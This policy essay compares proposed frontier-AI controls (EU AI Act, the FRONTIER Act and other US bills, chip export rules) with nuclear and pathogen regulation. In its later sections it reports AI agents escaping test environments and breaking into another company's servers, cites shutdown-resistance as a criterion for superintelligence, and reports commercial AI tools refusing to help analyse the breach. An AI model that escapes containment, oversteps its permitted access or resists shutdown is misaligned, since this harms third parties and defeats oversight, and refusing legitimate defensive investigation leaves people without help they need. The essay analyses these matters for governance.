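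The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, and ask the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

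The Commission can halt a model, but only within the European market, and a developer might leave that market rather than change its product. The Commission's usual process, which starts with documents and tests, is slower than an American export letter, but it gives the provider more chance to show that the officials are wrong.

### Bills that would let officials stop a model

The bills before Congress differ most in what has to happen before the government can act.

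| Bill | Who is covered | What would stop a model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House, July 2026) | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House, July 2026) | Developers of the most powerful systems | Certain catastrophic incidents | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (both chambers, September 2026) | Developers of advanced AI | Meeting the bill's definition of superintelligence, plus a general pause | Congress, then a new agency |
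| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate, September 2025) | Anyone who deploys a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Failure to take part in federal testing | Department of Energy |

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the last of these. A developer that deployed a model without joining the testing programme would owe a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A developer that joined could apparently still release a model that had done badly in the tests, because the department would recommend permanent rules to Congress instead of deciding whether each model could be released. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would also set up testing before deployment but leave incident reporting voluntary.

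Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI said its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers of developer:

- Every developer above the training threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. These include theft of the weights and loss of control over a model, even if nobody is hurt.
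- A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, must also register, follow a published safety framework and pay for an annual audit.
- A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, must also hire a licensed verification organisation to judge continuously whether its precautions are good enough.

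The bill defines precautions as good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verification organisation would therefore have to do something like the cost-benefit calculation that economists recommend, but with little evidence about the probability of a disaster. It would also get its income from the company it was judging. The bill requires a yearly government report on whether these organisations remain independent of the industry.

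Under the bill text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), a large developer would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before operating a frontier model. This resembles registration for select agents, except that officials would not have to approve the developer's security first. The bill also differs from reactor licensing, because a developer could train and release a model unless an official ordered it to stop, such as through an emergency order.

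1. The secretary makes a preliminary decision that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The secretary issues a provisional order, which may restrict training, release or use inside the company. It expires after 45 days.
3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
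4. Every order must give its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk passes.
5. The developer can demand a fast hearing at which the secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime. The maximum penalty for breaching the ordinary reporting and audit duties is $1 million per violation per day.

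In return, the bill would preempt state rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still apply their general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, points out that the bill does not tie preemption to the federal duties, so states might still be unable to enforce their own reporting rules if a court struck down the federal ones on free speech grounds.

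The commentary also finds gaps in how the government would learn about a danger. The bill gives officials no power to issue subpoenas after an incident, no money to run the new office and no protection for employees who report their employer. Officials could raise the training threshold but not lower it, which would become a serious weakness if better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

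### One dangerous model under three bills

Suppose a developer discovers two weeks before a planned release that its new model can break into a power grid's control systems without help. The model is still on the developer's servers and has harmed nobody.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could probably act before anyone was hurt. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as helping to create a cyber weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A long winter blackout could kill 50 people, but it might not do $1 billion of property damage, because most of the cost would be lost business.

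It is harder to say whether the risk is imminent. With release two weeks away, the secretary could call the risk "impending". If the developer cancelled the release and kept the model in a secure test environment, it would have a good argument that a dangerous ability alone is not an imminent danger.

The secretary might also not find out in time. A newly discovered ability is not by itself a critical safety incident, so the 72-hour reporting deadline for incidents would not apply. A large developer would have to send the government a summary of the risks from its internal models, but normally only every three months. If the developer belonged to the top tier, its verification organisation would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours of deciding that the risk was imminent. The Canary Institute estimates in its commentary that this tier contains about five companies.

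**Under the AI Kill Switch Act**, the government would have to wait, because no catastrophic incident has occurred in this case. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, and that developers would have to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down. That requirement would still help later, because a developer needs a working way to obey a shutdown order. It would help much less after a developer had published the weights.

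**Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act**, the result depends on the definition of superintelligence. The bill, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Its criteria include being able to enter secured systems without authorisation, speed up AI research and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The model in the example clearly meets the first criterion.

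If meeting one criterion were enough, the bill would ban the model's release without requiring any official to judge whether an attack was likely. It would probably also ban some existing systems, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's servers. If a model had to meet all the criteria, the ban might not cover this one, although the general pause could still stop the developer from training its successor.

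Export regulations might be the quickest tool available. Officials could send a letter the same day, without proving that 50 people might die. But the letter would restrict only foreign access. If the developer could reliably check nationality, an American user with bad intentions could still get the model.

### After the November elections

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and all will lapse with the current Congress. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and possibly a House vote on a larger package in December. The elections have since changed who will decide what replaces it.

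Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors.

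The change to preemption would make federal law a minimum that states could exceed. It should win over Democrats who do not want to override California law, but it removes much of what developers and Republicans wanted from a federal law. Erin Houchin, one of the original Republican sponsors of the draft that preceded the bill, had warned against a patchwork of fifty state laws.

Democrats would still need at least four Republican senators to pass most bills, because ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. If President Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Representative Ted Lieu plans to keep pushing the Kill Switch Act, which he introduced with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to build on the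 Sanders-Casar ban, but a general pause seems the least likely of these proposals to win enough Republican votes.

### Fast orders and political favouritism

The argument for letting an official issue an emergency order without a prior court hearing is that the hearing could come too late. OpenAI's agents spent days attacking Hugging Face before OpenAI realised its role, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

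A mistaken order is also expensive. If a suspension costs the developer and its customers $50 million a day, 45 days cost $2.25 billion, which is worth paying if the suspension removes more than a 0.225% chance of a $1 trillion loss. But, as in the hydrogen bomb case, almost any order looks justified if nobody tests the official's estimate of that chance. The written finding and the secretary's duty to defend it at a hearing are therefore the most important safeguards in the FRONTIER Act, because they force the government to produce evidence for that estimate.

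Those safeguards were missing in June. The letter was secret until a news organisation obtained it, it set no public standard that Anthropic could meet, and it came from an administration that was already fighting the company in court. Hegseth, whose department had blacklisted Anthropic, celebrated the order and said each passing day proved him right. The security concern may have been real, but outsiders could not tell whether the order was a response to an emergency or a punishment. A developer that expects to be punished for disagreeing with officials may stop telling them about its models' dangers.

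Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a frontier model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein similarly concludes from the episode that Congress needs to set meaningful standards and define a process.

The FRONTIER Act would do some of this, but the decision would still belong to the commerce secretary, who sent the June letter and whom the president can dismiss at will. A verification organisation could refer a danger to the secretary, but the secretary could act without a referral and would not have to act on one. Congress might once have given the decision to commissioners whom the president could not easily dismiss. According to the Canary Institute's commentary, a Supreme Court ruling in June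 2026 ended that kind of protection for agency officials.

Congress could instead limit the secretary's power by requiring an outside assessment within a few days of a provisional order and by making the secretary explain why rival models with similar abilities remain available. The second requirement would have addressed Anthropic's most persuasive complaint. It would cause little delay in a real emergency, because the explanation could follow the order.

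Under the bill, an emergency order is the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause is meant to prevent another improvised order like the one in June. But an official who wanted to avoid the hearing could give a different reason, such as foreign military intelligence, and use the export regulations again. The clause would work better if it covered restrictions with the same effect, whatever reason the government gives.

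## Whether the reasons for nuclear and biological controls hold for frontier AI

Governments designed nuclear and biological controls around particular facts about the materials. Plutonium is scarce, plague bacteria reproduce, and either can kill a great many people. A control that depends on one of these facts may fail for a technology where that fact doesn't hold. The table compares six features that affect which controls can work.

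| Feature | Nuclear material | Dangerous pathogens | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium or enriched uranium | None for most agents | Advanced chips, needed in bulk mainly for training |
| Ease of detection | Large plants and radiation reveal it | Hard, because a small laboratory is enough | Data centres are visible, but their work is not |
| Capable actors | Nine countries with weapons | Many trained microbiologists | A few leading developers, with others months behind |
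| Ease of copying | Impossible | A skilled person can regrow a sample | Anyone with the file can copy it exactly |
| Lawful uses | Power, medicine and research | Research, vaccines and diagnosis | Much of the work people do on computers |
| Evidence of mass harm | Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Chernobyl | Natural epidemics, and a few attacks and leaks | None on that scale so far |

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, but running a copy of it may take only a server or two. Every nuclear bomb, by contrast, needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium.

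Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. Even the owner may not know what its models are doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signs that OpenAI's models were breaking out of their test environments. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that an internal research model the company never intended to release drove most of the activity. An outside inspector would have had little chance of knowing what that model could do.

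Only about five companies would fall into the top tier of the FRONTIER Act, but others are not far behind. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model. Even sceptics thought the model roughly matched the best public models of early 2026, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*.

Mistaken controls do more harm when a technology has many lawful uses. Almost nobody had a use for plutonium when Congress stopped companies from owning it in 1946, but when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, it cut off every customer, whatever they used the models for.

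No known AI accident or attack has killed people on the scale of a nuclear explosion or an epidemic. The case for the strictest controls therefore rests on forecasts and on smaller incidents.

### Chips as the counterpart to fissile material

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material, because nobody can download them and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The United States therefore needs its allies' help to control this supply chain. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) mentions a Senate proposal to make countries such as the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

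American law already required a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to companies based in China and certain other countries wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). But a Chinese company could rent chips in a Malaysian data centre instead of buying them. The Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule it released on 16 November 2026.

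National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives such a company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that file monthly reports.

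The limit equals the power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The time needed for 10²⁶ operations, the FRONTIER Act's training threshold, would be:

10²⁶ ÷ (750 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or more than ten years

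The limit is therefore low enough to prevent a company from training a frontier model at one rented site, though the company could still run or adapt an existing model there. A company might instead rent 700 chips from each of several data centres. The rule counts linked data centres together, but officials would have to discover the link, just as they would with a customer who split a DNA order among suppliers.

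Smugglers have allegedly moved far more than 750 chips. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the indictment of three people connected to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers, that at least $510 million worth went to China, and that the defendants used bogus equipment to pass audits. If a server with eight chips costs $300,000, $510 million would buy about 13,600 chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven months. Auditors may have to turn a server on to discover that it is a dummy, whereas nuclear inspectors can test a container for radiation.

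Political decisions have also weakened enforcement. Prosecutors revealed another smuggling case on the same day in December 2025 that President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then and Nvidia later halted H200 shipments.

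The department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, in 2024 but did not blacklist it until 23 November 2026. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Chip controls are an unreliable safety measure if officials relax them whenever they want better relations with the country they restrict.

### Cheaper training and published weights

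Chip controls also weaken as developers learn to train models with less computation. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After four years, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴, which 750 chips could perform in seven weeks. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs has not fallen like this. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) adds that small, hidden and decentralised models challenge the assumption that dangerous systems need large, trackable clusters of chips.

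Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can use it without the chips needed to train it. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by "at most a few months". They do not measure the gap, but judging by Kimi K3, open-weight models are roughly half a year behind the best public models. They are probably further behind the models that developers keep to themselves.

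A Just Security article argues that China's open-weight models expose the limits of a strategy of controlling access to key technologies. The models show that chip controls have not kept China far behind, but not how well Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips. Even a six-month delay may be valuable if software companies use it to fix the flaws that a new model can find.

The November rule also repealed a never-enforced control on exporting the weights of advanced models. American export law now restricts chips more tightly but has no standing rule specifically for model weights.

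### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then added others from their reference lists. The review includes only works that focus on AI risks or governance, draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and make recommendations.

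Researchers used the comparison in four areas:

- the early development and control of a powerful technology
- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation

The reviewed writers on domestic regulation were fairly optimistic about adapting rules from nuclear power. Those who wrote about an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency were more doubtful, because software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and changes faster than institutions can respond. Private companies also lead AI development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Baker (2023) was more hopeful, arguing that inspectors could manage if they concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods early.

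Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even where the two differ, because a failed nuclear policy can be a warning. For example, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control in 1946 because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could make the same objection to American chip controls. "Chips for Peace", a Lawfare proposal modelled on Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, tries to address this objection by having members share AI's benefits as well as restrict chip sales to outsiders.

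The way Hatz selected the works limits what the review can prove, because someone who thinks nuclear history is irrelevant to AI is unlikely to write a paper drawing lessons from it. The 43 works are good evidence that researchers find the comparison useful, but weak evidence that nuclear controls would work for AI.

### Are pathogens a better comparison?

In some ways, pathogens resemble AI models more closely than nuclear material does. Both can be copied, many people study them for good reasons, and an inspector often cannot tell from the equipment what its owner intends. The select agent system therefore checks people and facilities instead of relying on counts of material. An AI regulator could do the same for companies that test dangerous capabilities.

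A stolen pathogen is harder to use than a stolen model. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) explains that biological misuse has traditionally required years of training, monitored materials and "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people learn in a laboratory. Someone who copies a model's weights can use the model without understanding how it works. Frontier AI also has far more users. The FBI can check the 8,902 people approved to handle select agents, but it could not check everyone who uses a chatbot.

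The comparison works best for narrow parts of AI that involve biology. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes controls on newly created data that could teach a model to make pathogens more dangerous. It criticises existing research policies for relying on what scientists can "reasonably" anticipate, and recommends more objective rules that also cover privately funded laboratories, which would avoid two weaknesses of the grant conditions. The controls would not affect data that is already public, so their value depends on how much more dangerous the new data would be.

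*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends further safeguards throughout a biological AI model's life, including tests before release, limits on access and monitoring of use. These safeguards would help while the developer hosts the model, but users could remove many of them from a published copy.

### Acting before a disaster

Officials tightened pathogen rules after the anthrax attacks had killed people. Supporters of early AI regulation do not want to wait for a comparable event. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Dario Amodei's July 2023 warning to a Senate committee that AI might let many more people carry out sophisticated biological attacks within two or three years. That period has now ended without a known attack of this kind. This doesn't prove him wrong, because more people may be able to carry out such an attack than have tried, but it shows how hard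 it is to base policy on such forecasts.

The best argument for early action is that some mistakes cannot be reversed. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can retrieve every copy, and a bankrupt developer cannot compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect its economic effects to arrive slowly because organisations take time to adapt, but accept that criminals can misuse it before those effects arrive. They propose resilience, or making society better able to withstand an attack from any source. For example, hospitals could find and fix flaws in their software, and DNA suppliers could screen more orders.

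Kapoor and Narayanan consider a government measure more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The June export letter did all three. A law requiring developers to contain their own hacking tests would be much less extraordinary by this standard, because agents have already escaped from such a test and the developer was responsible.

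Narayanan and Kapoor also object that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models. This is a serious problem for a policy that needs an exact figure, such as Weil's punitive damages, but it matters less for a cheap precaution that would be worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities.

Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) prompted Kapoor and Narayanan's second essay. They say he finds their account of AI's economic effects persuasive but is much more worried about its dangers. His side's strongest reply is that resilience takes time to build, and restrictions can provide that time. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, since they think tests before release could help defenders prepare. They also admit that the federal government is bad at the patient work resilience requires. But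 if officials treat restrictions as a substitute for that work, a cheaper training method could suddenly make the restrictions ineffective.

### What the Hugging Face break-in shows

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that a system that took its goals too literally would fail early tests, long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. That argument doesn't account for harm during testing, such as the break-in, in which the test itself led to an attack on another company. The break-in also shows that a rule that applies only when a developer releases a model can come too late.

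Critics blame people for the incident. An article from the University of Sydney calls it a gross failure of security governance by OpenAI, and *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that many observers thought OpenAI was shifting the blame to a "rogue" AI. They may be right, but human carelessness is a reason for oversight whether or not the AI acted on its own. The nuclear regulator shut down Peach Bottom because its operators were asleep.

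The response to the attack better supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, commercial AI tools refused to analyse the code because they could not distinguish the investigation from an attack. Jacobs reports that the company instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to review more than 17,000 actions and help contain the breach. A ban on capable open-weight models could have deprived Hugging Face of that tool.

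The incident shows that a developer can lose control of a capable system during a test, but one break-in with no known deaths is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

### Large firms and state power

Licensing could leave fewer companies in control of AI. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a developer that earns $5 billion but 40% for one that earns $50 million. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if many businesses rely on the same model, one flaw can expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers would also have the access needed to study safety.

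A legislature can reduce the burden by exempting smaller developers from the most expensive duties, as the FRONTIER Act would. But a small company may eventually be able to train a dangerous model cheaply. A legislature would do better to base the strictest duties on what a model can do and use public money to test small developers' models.

The worry about state power has more direct evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and fear that controls on AI would permanently expand the government's power over what people can build, publish and research. They also cite a 1995 bill by Senator Dianne Feinstein whose first draft would have criminalised distributing bomb-making information online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version.

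The strongest reply is that officials halted two models in June without any licensing law. A statute with published standards and quick court review might restrain officials more than present law. Still, a permanent licensing system would give them a chance to punish a developer each time it wanted to release a model. An emergency order that expires after 45 days carries less of that danger because officials have to justify interfering.

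### Which controls could transfer

Disclosure duties could be the easiest controls to apply to frontier AI, because they do not depend on scarce materials. They would have to cover internal models and near misses, or cases like the July test would go unreported until somebody else suffered harm. Those who report honestly would also need some protection from lawsuits and political retaliation.

Checks on customers could also work for models that run on a developer's own servers. A developer can vet the few organisations that want advanced hacking or biological capabilities, much as officials vet laboratories that want select agents. The government would need to set the criteria and allow appeals. Licensing could work for chips too, but officials would need to verify where the chips are and who uses them, and to review the limits often as training becomes cheaper.

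Prior approval would need larger changes to suit AI. A reactor is dangerous mainly once it operates, so licensing it before then is early enough, but an AI model can do damage while its developer is testing it. Requiring approval for dangerous tests, and inspecting the containment, would therefore fit AI better than requiring approval only at release. This would resemble select agent registration more than reactor licensing. Regulators also lack an agreed way to decide whether a model is safe enough, so a general licensing system would give officials too much discretion for now.

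Strict liability and compulsory insurance could carry over to limited AI activities such as hacking tests. Putting all liability on the developer would make more sense for a model the developer controls than for one a customer has modified. The nuclear insurance pool is a poor template for AI because there are few leading developers, and the same catastrophe could bankrupt most of them.

Secrecy could protect unreleased model weights and some new biological data, but it would work badly for general AI methods, which researchers around the world already know. Even the Manhattan Project could not keep its secrets from Soviet spies. Ord, cited in Hatz's review, treats that failure as a warning to AI developers.

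State ownership of nuclear material depended on officials being able to find, count and take back the material. A government could own the largest data centres and ban private frontier training, but that would work only while training needed large sites. Owning the original weights also would not give the government control of copies elsewhere.

The smallpox ban depends on the virus no longer circulating and having only two authorised stocks. No similar conditions hold for AI, so a worldwide ban on dangerous models would be much harder to enforce. A narrower ban on publishing certain weights could work against developers under a country's jurisdiction. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a version of this, in which developers release a model more openly only if tests show that it is safe enough. If foreign developers published similar weights a few months later, such a ban would delay access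 to them by only those months.
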